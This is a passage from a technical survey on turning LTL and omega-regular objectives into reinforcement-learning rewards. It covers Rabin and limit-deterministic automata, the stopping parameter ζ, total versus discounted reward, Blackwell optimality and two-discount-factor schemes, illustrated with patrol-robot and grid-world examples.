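The Rabin automaton has one pair for settling in g₀ and another for settling in g₁. Under the g₀ reward, an agent that lands in g₁ pays R₋ for every step it rests there, because g₀ doesn't hold. It does better to go again, which takes it back to the start with probability 1 − p and into the forbidden cell with probability p. If x is the probability of reaching g₀ from the start under this policy, then

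x = p + (1 − p)(1 − p)x, so x = 1/(2 − p).

The same calculation for the g₁ reward gives 1/(1 + p). At p = 1/2 both policies succeed with probability 2/3. At p = 0.9 the policy for the g₁ reward succeeds with probability about 0.53, and the other with probability about 0.91. Raising γ or R₋ doesn't help, because each reward treats one of the two acceptable outcomes as a failure.

The 2014 proof relies on a false proposition, which the paper states without proof. It says that a policy that satisfies the objective with probability one must satisfy the same Rabin pair wherever it ends up. The grid world is a counterexample, because the successful policy satisfies one pair if it lands in g₀ and the other if it lands in g₁.

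Hahn and colleagues also found a failure with a single pair whose bad set is empty, which is a Büchi condition. In their example, one action satisfies the objective with certainty, while another leads at random to one of two cells. When the chance of reaching the first cell exceeds 1/2, the second action has the higher long-run average reward, which is also why the patrol robot took the risky route.

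### Why no better reward on the same automaton helps

In a memoryless translation, the reward depends only on the automaton's current transition, though the designer may still tune parameters such as γ and R₋ to the environment. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022) concluded in *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* that Rabin automata have no such translation in general, so a reward of this kind cannot always handle all the pairs at once.

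A version of one of their examples shows the problem. At every step a robot is at one of two chargers, c or d, and it must eventually stay at one of them forever. A Rabin automaton with a single state recognises this objective, using one pair for each charger. Since the automaton has no memory, a reward based on it consists of two numbers, r_c for a step at c and r_d for a step at d.

Suppose that the robot is sent into one of two halls with equal probability. In the first hall it starts at c and can stay there or visit d, but after each visit to d it has to return to c. In the second hall, c and d swap roles. Staying put satisfies the objective with certainty in both halls. But if r_d is at least r_c, then alternating between c and d in the first hall earns at least as much at every step as staying put. If r_c is at least r_d, the same is true in the second hall. So for any values of r_c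 and r_d, some reward-optimal policy violates the objective with probability one half, under both discounted and limit-average reward. Total reward doesn't help either, because it adds up the same rewards.

The paper's own theorem is more general and uses mixtures of policies. Suppose two memoryless policies are both optimal, one settling at c and the other at d. Under many criteria, a policy that chooses between their actions by coin toss at every step is also optimal. But a robot following this mixed policy keeps visiting both chargers forever, which violates the objective. A translation can therefore exist only if the automaton's accepting sets are closed under union, and its rejecting sets are too. For accepting sets, this means that if the automaton accepts runs that settle into one set of its states and runs that settle into another, it also accepts runs that keep visiting all the states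 in both. Rabin conditions guarantee closure under union for rejecting sets but not for accepting sets.

The paper lists limit-average reward among the criteria that allow this mixing, but the mixing step can fail for that criterion. Suppose staying in either of two states earns 1 per step and moving between them earns 0. The policies "always go to the first state" and "always go to the second" both average 1, but tossing a coin between them at each step averages 1/2. The two-hall argument doesn't use mixtures, so the impossibility still holds for limit-average reward.

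The paper also explains the result through the opposite objective. If a reward ranked policies by their probability of satisfying the Rabin condition, its negative would rank them by their probability of violating it. Every ordinary reward has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless. But if c and d both lie off a central hub, a policy must alternate between them forever to violate the condition. A deterministic memoryless policy cannot do this because it always takes the same exit from the hub.

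These results rule out a reward with no memory beyond the Rabin automaton's own, but a little more memory can be enough. If the automaton for the two chargers also stores the robot's previous position, the objective can be expressed as "switch chargers only finitely often", which needs only one Rabin pair.

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues showed in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) that rewards can follow a single pair if the discount factor varies with the type of state. For k pairs, they make one copy of the product per pair and let the agent switch between copies. Switching counts as bad, so the agent can do it only finitely often. When an opponent controls some of the moves, as in their setting, the copies guarantee only a lower bound on the probability of success. Without an opponent, this bound is exact, because the agent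 can wait until it reaches an end component that satisfies one pair and then switch to that pair's copy. In the grid world, the agent would go once, see where it had landed and then choose a pair.

### One guess: limit-deterministic automata

Limit-deterministic Büchi automata also let the agent postpone the choice, but they don't need bad transitions. Such an automaton has two parts. The first has no accepting transitions and may offer a choice of next state. The second contains all the accepting transitions, is deterministic and has no transitions back to the first. The automaton accepts a run if some series of choices leads to infinitely many accepting transitions.

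For FG b, the automaton waits for a while and then guesses, once, that b will hold from now on.

| Automaton state | If b holds | If b fails |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | stay, or move to Committed | stay |
| Committed | stay (accepting transition) | move to Failed |
| Failed | stay | stay |

If a run satisfies FG b, the automaton can move to Committed after b last fails and take accepting transitions for ever. If a run violates FG b, b eventually fails after any move to Committed, and the automaton gets stuck in Failed. The earlier proof that no deterministic Büchi automaton recognises FG b doesn't apply, because the right moment to commit depends on the rest of the run.

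In the product, the agent makes the guess. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) defines each product action as a pair (a, q′), where a is the action in the environment and q′ is the automaton's next state. For FG b, the product contains three copies of the environment, and whenever b holds in the Waiting copy, the agent can either keep waiting or commit. Committing has no effect on the original environment. The objective in the product is to take accepting transitions infinitely often, so a persistence objective in the original environment becomes a recurrence objective in the product.

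The guess doesn't change the best achievable probability. It can't raise it, because a run with infinitely many accepting transitions committed once and had b at every later step, so it satisfies FG b. When an optimal policy for FG b in the original environment succeeds, the states and actions that recur form, with probability one, an end component in which b always holds. An agent in the product can head for such a component, commit once it is inside, and then use only that component's actions, so the guess doesn't lower the probability either. The agent's current state determines whether it can keep b true forever, so it can choose when to commit without foreseeing the future.

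The patrol robot can meet the objective of recharging at every step from some point on with probability 0.9 by taking the risky route and committing once it has survived. On the steady route the probability is 0, because the robot fails at the next step without a recharge if it commits, and produces no accepting transitions if it never does. Both probabilities match the original scores for persistence.

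In the grid world, the automaton guesses which of the two cells the agent will settle in. The agent goes once, sees whether it has landed in g₀ or g₁, commits to that cell and rests. It succeeds with probability 1 without a Rabin pair having to be picked in advance.

### When guessing is safe

Not every nondeterministic automaton allows the agent to guess safely. Hahn and colleagues give a Büchi automaton in which the agent has to guess each letter before seeing it. The automaton accepts every infinite sequence over a two-letter alphabet, because each sequence has a correct series of guesses. But if a fair coin picks the letters, the probability that the agent always guesses correctly is 0, even though the objective is certain to hold.

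An automaton is "good for MDPs" (Markov decision processes) if, in every finite MDP, the best probability of producing an accepting run in the product equals the best probability of satisfying the objective. *A Hierarchy of Nondeterminism* (2022) describes the same condition as a game against nature, in which the automaton's choices must not prevent the player from maximising the probability of an accepting run. Deterministic automata meet the condition trivially. The usual constructions of limit-deterministic Büchi automata also meet it, and they cover every omega-regular objective. However, these automata can be large, and building one from an LTL formula can take time doubly exponential in the formula's length.

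Many formulas need no special construction. Hahn and colleagues ran standard software on 1,000 random LTL formulas, and it produced a deterministic Büchi automaton for 315. They showed that the automata for another 115 were good for MDPs without modification. Their check found no proof for 501 and ran out of time on the other 69.

The condition guarantees that a good way of guessing exists, but the agent still has to learn it. One of the paper's test models has five counters that start at 12, and each action lowers one counter by 1 unless it is already at zero. The objective is for the sum of the counters to be odd from some point on. The sum alternates between even and odd until the agent has emptied a counter. The agent can then wait for an odd sum and keep choosing the empty counter. The usual three-state automaton lets the agent commit at any odd sum, so for at least a dozen steps the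 agent can commit too early, and it can never undo that guess. The agent didn't reliably learn an optimal policy with this automaton. Under the same training settings, it did with a four-state automaton that allows committing only after two odd sums in a row.

A smaller automaton isn't always easier to learn with. In another model, the agent learned the optimal policy using a 275-state automaton with at most two choices per step, but failed with a 7-state limit-deterministic one. Hand-built "forgiving" automata also let the agent correct some wrong guesses.

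Guessing removes the need to choose a Rabin pair, but the other flaw in the 2014 method remains. A fixed reward for each accepting transition in the product still gives more reward to runs that take those transitions more often. To avoid this, the 2018 paper by Hahn and colleagues gives each accepting transition a small chance of ending the run in success. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) instead adapts the discounting to the formula.

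## Total reward: exact for reaching and avoiding, approximate for recurrence

Without discounting, a reward counts the same whenever it arrives, as reachability requires. If a reward machine gives a reward of 1 the first time b holds and 0 at every other step, a policy's expected total reward is exactly its probability of reaching b. This holds for every policy and all transition probabilities, so total reward expresses reachability in the exact-value sense, the strictest of the four. In the earlier choice between a gamble on an immediate charger and a reliable charger at step 10, the expected totals are 0.9 and 1, so the agent now chooses the reliable one.

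For safety, the machine gives a reward of −1 at the first violation, so the expected total reward is minus the probability of a violation, which ranks policies correctly. Adding 1 to the reward at the first step makes the expected total equal to the probability of staying safe.

The same method works for any logical combination of reachability and safety requirements. The machine records which events have happened and whether the run would satisfy the combined requirement if no others ever happened. It gives a reward of 1 when that answer changes from no to yes, and −1 when it changes back. The answer can change only when an event happens for the first time, so it changes finitely often, and the total reward is 1 higher for runs that satisfy the requirement than for runs that don't. For example, an office robot that must reach the break room and never enter the conference room gets 1 on reaching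 the break room, and loses it if it enters the conference room later.

For a single reachability requirement, the machine needs one bit of memory so that it rewards only the first visit to b. If it gave a reward of 1 at every visit, a policy with an even chance of three visits or none would have an expected total of 1.5 and beat a policy that is certain to make exactly one visit. The alternative to memory is an absorbing state, which the agent enters at the goal and can never leave. *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem* (2026) assumes a single absorbing goal state that gives no reward.

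### What undiscounted totals cost to compute

Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the maximum, over the available actions, of the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. An algorithm starts with a guess for each state's value and repeatedly replaces it with the right-hand side of the equation. If two sets of guesses differ by at most d in every state, they differ by at most γd after one update. Under discounting, γ is less than 1, so the update is a contraction and all guesses converge to the same solution. For total reward, γ is 1, so the gap need not shrink, and the equation can have several solutions.

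Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, give an example with three states. From the first, one action leads to a state worth 1, where the agent succeeds forever, and the other leads to a dead end, where it stays and earns nothing. The Bellman equation for the dead end is V = V, which any number solves. An algorithm that settles on V = 2 sends the agent to the dead end. The example uses two discount factors, one of them set to 1, but the dead end has the same equation under plain total reward. The paper makes the solution unique by fixing the value at 0 in every group of states that the agent never leaves under its policy and that contains no accepting state. But a learner doesn't know in advance which groups these are.

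Starting every value at zero also avoids the false solutions. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that the true reachability value is the smallest solution of its equation, and that updates from zero climb towards it. After n updates, each value is the best probability of reaching the goal within n steps. Getting close to the true value can take many updates. Suppose the robot has to win 20 fair coin tosses in a row to reach the charger, and each loss sends it back to the start. It is certain to get there, but it needs about 2.1 million tosses on average, so the updates also run into the millions. The general guarantee in *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) likewise requires a number of updates exponential in the number of states.

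Even the correct values may not identify a good policy. If the robot can either wait or drive to a charger that it is certain to reach, both actions have value 1, because a robot that waits now can still drive later, but a robot that always waits never recharges. Hahn and colleagues (2018) have the agent choose at random among the actions with the highest value, so it can't wait for ever.

Researchers who study shortest-path problems, where an agent must reach a goal at the lowest expected cost, deal with idle loops by giving every step a positive cost. *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022) suggests adding a small amount ε to every zero cost. This works when some policy is certain to reach the goal. If every policy carries some risk of stranding the agent, every policy has infinite expected cost, because a stranded agent incurs ε at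 every step forever. Expected cost then can't distinguish a 1 per cent risk of stranding from a 50 per cent risk.

Discounting penalizes delay, which makes the solution unique and breaks the tie between waiting and driving, but also prevents discounting from expressing reachability exactly. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Hansen, 2012) points out that under discounting, a policy that circles forever without reaching the goal has a finite cost, which may be lower than that of the best policy that is certain to arrive. The standard algorithms still converge for undiscounted problems of this kind, but the proof can't use contraction unless every policy is certain to reach the goal.

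### Infinite totals

The reward for a first visit has a finite total because the agent can earn it only once. According to *Approximating Fixpoints of Approximated Functions* (2025), if rewards are nonnegative, the best expected total is finite exactly when all positive rewards lie outside end components. Recurrence needs positive rewards inside an end component, because the events that must keep happening are there.

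With a reward of 1 for each recharge, both patrol routes have an infinite expected total, even though the risky one has a 0.1 chance of earning nothing. A route that succeeded one time in a million would have the same infinite expected total. Total reward can distinguish a policy that might satisfy recurrence from one that never does, but it can't distinguish a 0.9 probability of satisfying it from a probability of 1.

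For persistence, the natural reward is −1 for each step without a recharge. The risky robot breaks down with probability 0.1 and then receives −1 on every step, and the steady robot receives −1 on nine steps out of ten. Both therefore have an expected total of minus infinity, although the risky robot satisfies persistence with probability 0.9 and the steady robot with probability 0. This reward does work if some policy satisfies persistence with probability 1, because a policy has a finite expected total only if b almost surely stops failing at some point.

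A cleverer reward can't restore exact value, however much memory it has. Suppose some reward gave a total of 1 to every run where b recurs and 0 to every other run. Build a run as follows:

1. Let b hold at every step until the running total exceeds 2/3. This must happen, because if b went on holding for ever the total would converge to 1.
2. Let b fail at every step until the running total falls below 1/3. This must also happen, because if b never held again the total would converge to 0.
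3. Repeat both steps for ever.

In this run b holds infinitely often, so its total should be 1. But the running total keeps rising above 2/3 and falling below 1/3, so it has no limit. Swapping b and not-b gives the same result for persistence.

### Stopping at accepting transitions

Hahn and colleagues therefore replace recurrence with a reachability problem that approximates it. They start from the product of the environment and a limit-deterministic automaton, choose a number ζ between 0 and 1, and add a new absorbing state t. Each accepting transition leads to t with probability 1 − ζ, and the probabilities of its original destinations are multiplied by ζ. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching t and 0 otherwise. The designer can set this up without knowing the transition probabilities, by ending the run with probability 1 − ζ after each accepting transition.

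A run is still going after n accepting transitions with probability ζⁿ. If accepting transitions recur forever, this probability tends to zero, so a run that satisfies the objective almost surely stops and earns a reward of 1, however rarely the transitions occur. The robot reaches t with probability 1 on the steady patrol route and 0.9 on the risky route, whatever ζ is. At ζ = 0.99, the steady robot takes about 1,000 steps on average, compared with 100 for a risky robot that survives.

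The approximation is wrong when a run takes some accepting transitions and then fails. A run with n of them gets a reward of 1 − ζⁿ instead of 0. Suppose one route lets the robot recharge 50 times and then always breaks it, while another gives it a 0.3 chance of recharging for ever and otherwise never lets it recharge.

| Route | Probability of recurrence | Expected total, ζ = 0.99 | Expected total, ζ = 0.999 |
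|---|---|---|---|
| 50 recharges, then breakdown | 0 | about 0.39 | about 0.05 |
| Recharges for ever with probability 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

At ζ = 0.99 the agent takes the route that is certain to fail, but at ζ = 0.999 it chooses correctly. Its choice changes at about ζ = 0.993.

### How large ζ must be

The main theorem of the 2018 paper is that for every environment and objective there is a threshold below 1 such that, for every ζ above it, any policy that maximises the probability of reaching t also maximises the probability of satisfying the objective. The proof bounds the false credit. Let f be the average number of accepting transitions a policy takes before its run settles into the set of states where it will remain. The probability of reaching t is never below the true probability of success, and exceeds it by at most (1 − ζ)f because 1 − ζᵏ is at most k(1 − ζ).

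The product has finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so f has a largest value among them, and there is a positive gap δ between the best success probability and the next best. The ranking is guaranteed to be correct once (1 − ζ)f < δ for this largest f. In the example with 50 recharges, f = 50 and δ = 0.3, which gives ζ > 0.994, close to the exact figure.

Both f and δ depend on the transition probabilities, so the designer can't calculate the threshold without them. Suppose the first route is now a worn loop, where the robot breaks down for good with probability q after each recharge. It is certain to break down eventually, so recurrence still has probability 0. The robot reaches t before breaking down with probability

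(1 − ζ) / (1 − ζ + ζq).

With ζ = 0.999, this is about 0.09 for q = 0.01 and about 0.91 for q = 0.0001, so the agent correctly prefers the route with a 0.3 chance of success in the first case but not in the second. The states, actions and labels are the same in both cases, and for any fixed ζ a small enough q produces the error. The construction therefore gives an optimal policy in a known environment, where ζ can be chosen to suit it, but with a fixed ζ it isn't an optimality-preserving translation.

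However, if some policy satisfies the objective with probability 1, every ζ strictly between 0 and 1 works. A policy reaches t with probability 1 only if it has no chance of ending up in a set of states without accepting transitions, so false credit cannot raise this probability to 1 for a policy that might fail. The designer therefore needs to know only that some policy is certain to succeed in order to choose ζ.

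### The experiments with ζ

Hahn and colleagues implemented the construction in a tool called Mungojerrie and tested it on 21 models with 3 to 122 environment states. They used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. The models included their two counterexamples to the earlier Rabin rewards, and the grid and traffic network that Sadigh and colleagues had used. For every model, a model checker with full access to the environment confirmed the learner's computed probability of success.

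In 19 of the 21 models the best probability of success was 1, so in theory any ζ would have worked. In the other two it was 0.5 and 0.823. The experiments show that learning with this method can work in small environments, but they hardly test the harder problem of choosing ζ when success is uncertain.

The model "deferred" shows that ζ matters in practice even when the theory allows any value. It has 41 states and a single decision. Action a leads through a chain of accepting transitions to a component that has none. Action b leads through a chain without accepting transitions to an accepting end component, so only b satisfies the objective. For each value of ζ, the paper averages five experiments, each of which trains the learner for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps.

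With ζ near 0, the learner rated a and b equally good, and the resulting mixture of the two satisfied the objective with probability 0.5. As ζ rose, that probability jumped to 1. The estimated value of a kept falling until it reached its true value of 0 at ζ = 0.9999. The theorem still holds, since b is strictly better at every ζ, but the difference can be too small to learn. For example, after 20 accepting transitions at ζ = 0.5, the false credit is within a millionth of 1.

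When ζ is large, the reward arrives late. At ζ = 0.9999, a successful run takes 10,000 accepting transitions on average before it stops, and an episode of 80 steps has less than a 1 per cent chance of ending in a reward. In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) instead give a reward of 1 at every accepting transition, whether or not the run stops there. Each such transition stops the run with probability 1 − ζ, so the probability of stopping equals 1 − ζ times the expected total reward. The two rewards therefore rank all policies the same way, but with the second the learner receives a reward from the first accepting transition on.

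For the patrol robot at ζ = 0.99, the steady route is now worth 100 and the risky route 90, whereas plain total reward made both infinite. The totals are the same if the run never stops and each accepting transition earns ζⁱ, where i is the number of accepting transitions before it. Later rewards are then discounted only when an accepting transition occurs, so the nine steps between recharges don't reduce them. The version by Bozkurt and colleagues uses a second discount factor for the other steps.

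### Recurrence first, ordinary reward second

A designer may also care how well an agent performs while it satisfies the objective. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) combines the two goals by adding accepting transitions to a reward machine. The agent must first maximise the probability of taking accepting transitions infinitely often and then, among the policies that achieve this maximum, maximise discounted reward. An earlier paper by Hahn, Perez and colleagues, *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Lexicographic Omega-Regular Objectives*, ranks several omega-regular objectives by priority in the same way. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) uses long-run average reward as the second objective instead of discounted reward.

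In the 2023 paper's main example, a robot patrols the four corner rooms of an office, and an electrical wire hangs across the path between rooms A and B. The robot can avoid the wire by going from A to B through D and C and returning the same way. It can also try to fix the wire, which permanently disables the robot with probability 1/5 but otherwise opens the direct path. If the four corridors are equally long, a round takes six legs on the safe route and four on the short one. A reward of 1 per round then averages more on the risky route (0.8/4 = 0.2 per leg) than on the safe one (about 0.17). If completing a round is made an accepting event that takes priority over the reward, the robot chooses the safe patrol.

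To learn such a policy, the paper reduces the problem to maximizing total reward on two copies of the product. The first copy gives the ordinary rewards without discounting, and at each step the run moves to the second copy with probability 1 − λ, where λ is the discount factor, so the expected total in the first copy equals the discounted reward. The second copy is the stopping construction with parameter ζ, except that reaching t gives a large reward f. The best total is then approximately the discounted reward plus f times the probability of satisfying the objective. The objective takes priority if f is large enough, but the required size depends on the smallest difference in success probability between policies. The designer therefore has to choose a second parameter that depends on the environment.

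The combined problem may have no best policy. Suppose λ = 0.99 and a robot must recharge infinitely often, earning 1 for each step of work and 0 for each step of recharging. A robot that never recharged would earn 100. One that works for 500 steps before its first recharge earns at least 99.3 and can still satisfy recurrence, and with a longer delay it can earn more. No permitted policy reaches 100, so the paper's goal is a policy that comes within a chosen ε of this limit. Such a policy can follow the first copy's choices until the remaining discounted reward is negligible, then switch to the second copy's.

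This weakens one of the paper's proposed uses. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent earns points for hitting targets, and the designers assumed that it would also finish the race. The paper suggests requiring the agent to finish eventually, with the discounted points as the second priority. But if circling the targets earns more points than racing, a near-optimal agent circles until the remaining discounted points are negligible and only then heads for the finish, so a designer who wants a prompt finish has to include that in the requirement.

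Hahn and colleagues tested the method on nine problems with between 6 and 1,254 product states. Q-learning took from 0.3 to 165 seconds, and the values of the learned policies matched those that linear programming gave for the known environment. The safe office patrol needed 350,000 episodes. The construction uses undiscounted total reward, but the learner by default used a discount factor of 0.999. In the three office problems, it also started from high value estimates to encourage exploration. Discounting makes these estimates decay in loops that give no reward. Without it, they could persist forever, because the value equation in such a loop reduces to V = V, which holds for any number.

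## Discounted reward: close enough to one for a known environment, never for all

Even when a construction calls for undiscounted totals, discounting has advantages besides giving the Bellman equation a unique solution. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, point out that value iteration, policy iteration and linear programming all solve discounted problems without any assumptions about the environment's structure. Most recent algorithms for limit-average reward need such assumptions. A common one is that under each deterministic memoryless policy there is only one region where the agent can end up for good. Checking this is NP-hard even with complete knowledge of the environment, so no efficient method is known.

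A designer would therefore like γ to be close enough to 1 that discounting doesn't affect which policy is best. This is always possible in a known environment, but no single choice of reward and γ works for all transition probabilities, even for reachability.

### Blackwell's theorem

In 1962 David Blackwell proved that every finite environment with fixed rewards has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors from some point up to 1. Such a policy is Blackwell-optimal, and it also maximises limit-average reward. Grand-Clément and Petrik summarise a standard proof:

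1. Under a fixed deterministic memoryless policy, the values of the states solve a system of linear equations whose coefficients depend on γ. Each value is therefore a ratio of two polynomials in γ.
2. The difference between two policies' values in a given state is also a ratio of polynomials. It is either zero for every γ or zero for only finitely many.
3. There are finitely many such policies and states, so there is a largest γ below 1 at which two different value curves meet. Beyond that point the ranking of the policies never changes.

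By the same reasoning, the range of discount factors splits into finitely many intervals, with one memoryless policy optimal throughout each (*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, 2026).

The theorem takes the rewards as given, so it can't fix a bad reward. If the patrol robot earns 1 for each recharge, its Blackwell-optimal policy is still the risky route. The theorem helps when the undiscounted reward already expresses the objective. For example, a reward of 1 at the first b expresses reachability. Its discounted value approaches the probability of reaching b as γ approaches 1. Because there are only finitely many policies to compare, at some γ below 1 a policy that maximizes this probability also has the highest discounted value.

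The stopping construction approximates any omega-regular objective by a reachability problem, so discounting can also handle recurrence and persistence in a known environment. The designer must first choose a high enough ζ, and then a high enough γ.

### How close to one

A Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal for all γ above some threshold that depends on the policy, but other policies may also be optimal above that threshold. Grand-Clément and Petrik illustrate this with an agent that makes a single choice among three options. Option A gives a reward of 1 immediately. Option B gives 6 after one step and −8 after two. Option C gives 8/3 after one step and −16/9 after two.

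| γ | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.12 | 0.78 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −1.08 | 0.96 |

Option A is the only Blackwell-optimal choice, and it is optimal for every γ from 0.5 upwards. But at γ = 0.75, option C is also optimal, even though its undiscounted total is only 8/9. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the value of γ above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. In this example, it is 0.75.

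The table also shows why it isn't safe to raise γ only until the policy stops changing. Option A is best at 0.2, not at 0.4, and then again at 0.6. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that the optimal policy can switch back and forth between two alternatives at any finite list of discount factors, so a policy that has stayed the same over a long range of γ may still change at a higher value.

A calculation can give a guarantee where trial and error can't. Suppose every probability and every reward is a whole number divided by m, and no reward has a numerator larger than r in absolute value. For an environment with n states, Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that γ is high enough if

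1/(1−γ) ≥ 2N^(N/2+2) (L+1)^N, where N = 2n − 1 and L = 2n · r · m^(2n) · 4^n.

The proof turns each crossing of two value curves into a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients that also has a root at 1. A theorem from number theory gives a minimum distance between two roots of such a polynomial, so the crossing can't be too close to 1.

The quantity 1/(1−γ), the average number of steps before stopping, is called the effective horizon. For four states, probabilities in tenths and rewards of 0 and 1, the formula gives an effective horizon of about 10⁹¹ steps. Linear programming can still solve the problem in polynomial time, because its running time depends on the number of digits in γ, but the bound is useless for any method whose running time grows with the horizon.

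*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) improves on the earlier bounds by comparing only policies that differ in a single state, which leads to smaller polynomials. It treats two-player games, with ordinary environments as the one-player case. But better proofs can't make the horizon small in general, because the paper cites earlier constructions with n states in which the necessary horizon is of order 2^(n/3).

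Those constructions involve chance. In deterministic environments, a much shorter horizon is enough if the designer only wants the best long-run average. Allamigeon and colleagues report a 1996 result that a horizon above 8Wn³ is then sufficient, where n is the number of states and W is the largest absolute value of the integer rewards. For 12 states and rewards of 0 and 1, that is 13,824 steps. The bound depends only on the number of states and the rewards, so one discount factor can serve every deterministic environment with the same n and W, but this is no longer possible when transitions can have small probabilities.

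### Two discount factors

A discount added to the stopping construction applies equally to every step, but recurrence depends only on the accepting steps. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore use two discount factors. In the product environment, an accepting state gives a reward of 1 − γ_B, and the agent multiplies all later rewards by γ_B. Every other state gives no reward, and the agent multiplies later rewards by a second factor γ, closer to 1.

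A run that is always in accepting states earns (1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1. A run with only k accepting visits earns at most 1 − γ_B^k, the same false credit as in the stopping construction. A run whose accepting visits recur but lie far apart earns less than 1, because γ discounts every step between them.

Take γ_B = 0.99 for the patrol robot. The risky route is worth 0.9, since a surviving robot recharges at every step. On the steady route, nine ordinary steps follow each recharge, so its value V satisfies V = 0.01 + 0.99γ⁹V, which gives

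V = 0.01 / (1 − 0.99γ⁹).

The agent has to value this above 0.9 to choose correctly. The table also gives the value for longer loops.

| Steps between recharges | γ | Value of steady route | Correct choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.999 | about 0.53 | no |
| 10 | 0.9999 | about 0.92 | yes |
| 100 | 0.9999 | about 0.51 | no |
| 100 | 0.99999 | about 0.91 | yes |
| 1,000 | 0.99999 | about 0.50 | no |

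These figures are easy to predict if both factors are read as chances of stopping. The run ends in success with probability 1 − γ_B at each recharge, and in failure with probability 1 − γ at any other step. In each round of the ten-step loop at γ = 0.999, the chance of success is about 0.01 and the chance of failure is about 0.009, so success comes first a little more than half the time. For any γ below 1, failure is more likely than success if the loop is long enough.

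Bozkurt and colleagues prove that the value of every policy approaches its probability of satisfying the objective as γ approaches 1, provided that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) approaches 0. Setting 1 − γ_B = √(1 − γ) meets this condition, and pairs γ = 0.9999 with γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.999999 with γ_B = 0.999. The condition is needed because, if the two factors are equal, the scheme is ordinary discounting multiplied by 1 − γ, and the steady route's value tends to its long-run average of 0.1 instead of 1.

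The proof also shows how large γ has to be. If the agent returns to an accepting state after n + 1 steps on average, the value of that state is at least

1 / (1 + n(1−γ)/(1−γ_B) − n(1−γ)).

For the ten-step loop at γ = 0.999, this gives 0.529, just below the exact 0.530. The value is close to 1 only if n(1 − γ) is small compared with 1 − γ_B.

Moving γ_B closer to one reduces false credit but increases the loss from waiting, so γ must move closer to one as well. Suppose that failing policies make up to f accepting visits before they fail, and that the smallest gap between two policies' success probabilities is δ. False credit stays below δ/2 if 1 − γ_B is below δ/(2f). The loss from waiting stays below δ/2 if 1 − γ is below (1 − γ_B)δ/(2n), where n is the number of steps between visits. Together these conditions require a horizon of about 4fn/δ², not counting the time needed to reach the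 loop. With 50 visits before failure, nine steps between visits and a gap of 0.3, that is 20,000 steps.

Bozkurt and colleagues prove that every environment has some threshold for γ, but they define it using the smallest gap between policies and the largest error in the policies' values, neither of which a learner knows. In their experiments, they instead set γ_B to 0.99 and γ to 0.99999 and trained with Q-learning for 100,000 episodes.

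Both experiments used small grids in which a move could slip sideways. In one, the robot had to settle in a safe cell without touching an unsafe one, and the product environment had 80 states. The direct path carried a 0.2 risk of entering an unsafe cell, and the learned policy instead took a detour that made success almost certain. In the other, with 940 product states, the robot had to go back and forth between its charger and a baby, and alert an adult whenever the baby woke. The learned policy did this while staying out of the danger zone. Each grid had only 20 cells, so travel times were short compared with a horizon of 100,000 steps. The experiments show that the method can learn complicated objectives, but they don't test whether the same two numbers suit an environment with rare events.

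### Discounting only at accepting steps

If the discount on waiting causes the trouble, an obvious step is to remove it by setting γ to exactly 1. Rewards are then discounted only when the agent visits an accepting state, which is called eventual discounting. Xuan and colleagues list several later papers that use the reward of Bozkurt and colleagues in this form, including a 2023 paper by Voloshin and colleagues.

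A run with k accepting visits now earns exactly 1 − γ_B^k, and one with infinitely many earns 1, however far apart the visits are. The stopping construction with ζ = γ_B gives the same values. Hahn and colleagues present their version as an improvement on the two-factor scheme because it leaves only one parameter to choose.

False credit remains, so a fixed γ_B still fails in some environments, as a fixed ζ did. As with plain total reward, the Bellman equation no longer has a unique solution unless every state in a dead region (one that the agent never leaves and that contains no accepting state) has the value 0.

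Xuan and colleagues prove that this condition is enough for a fixed policy by separating the accepting states, where discounting still applies, from the others. The discount at the accepting states is enough to determine their values, and these determine the values of the other states from which the agent eventually reaches an accepting state or a dead region.

Starting every value at zero meets the condition. That leaves the question of speed, which Xuan and Wang (2024), in *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward*, answer for a fixed policy. A single update need not reduce the largest error, but a long enough series of updates always does. Let k be the number of non-accepting states outside the dead regions, and let ε be a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities. Then every k + 1 updates multiply the error bound by at most

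1 − (1 − γ_B)ε^k.

The steady patrol loop has nine ordinary states and every move is certain, so with γ_B = 0.99 the bound shrinks by 1 per cent every ten updates and halves in about 690. With only four ordinary states but probabilities as low as 0.1, it shrinks by one part in a million every five updates and takes about 3.5 million updates to halve. Setting γ to 1 therefore removes the effect of rare events on the values, but they can still slow down the computation. The guarantee also assumes that the transition probabilities are known and the policy stays fixed, so it doesn't cover a learner that improves its policy as it goes.

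### Why no discounted reward works for all transition probabilities

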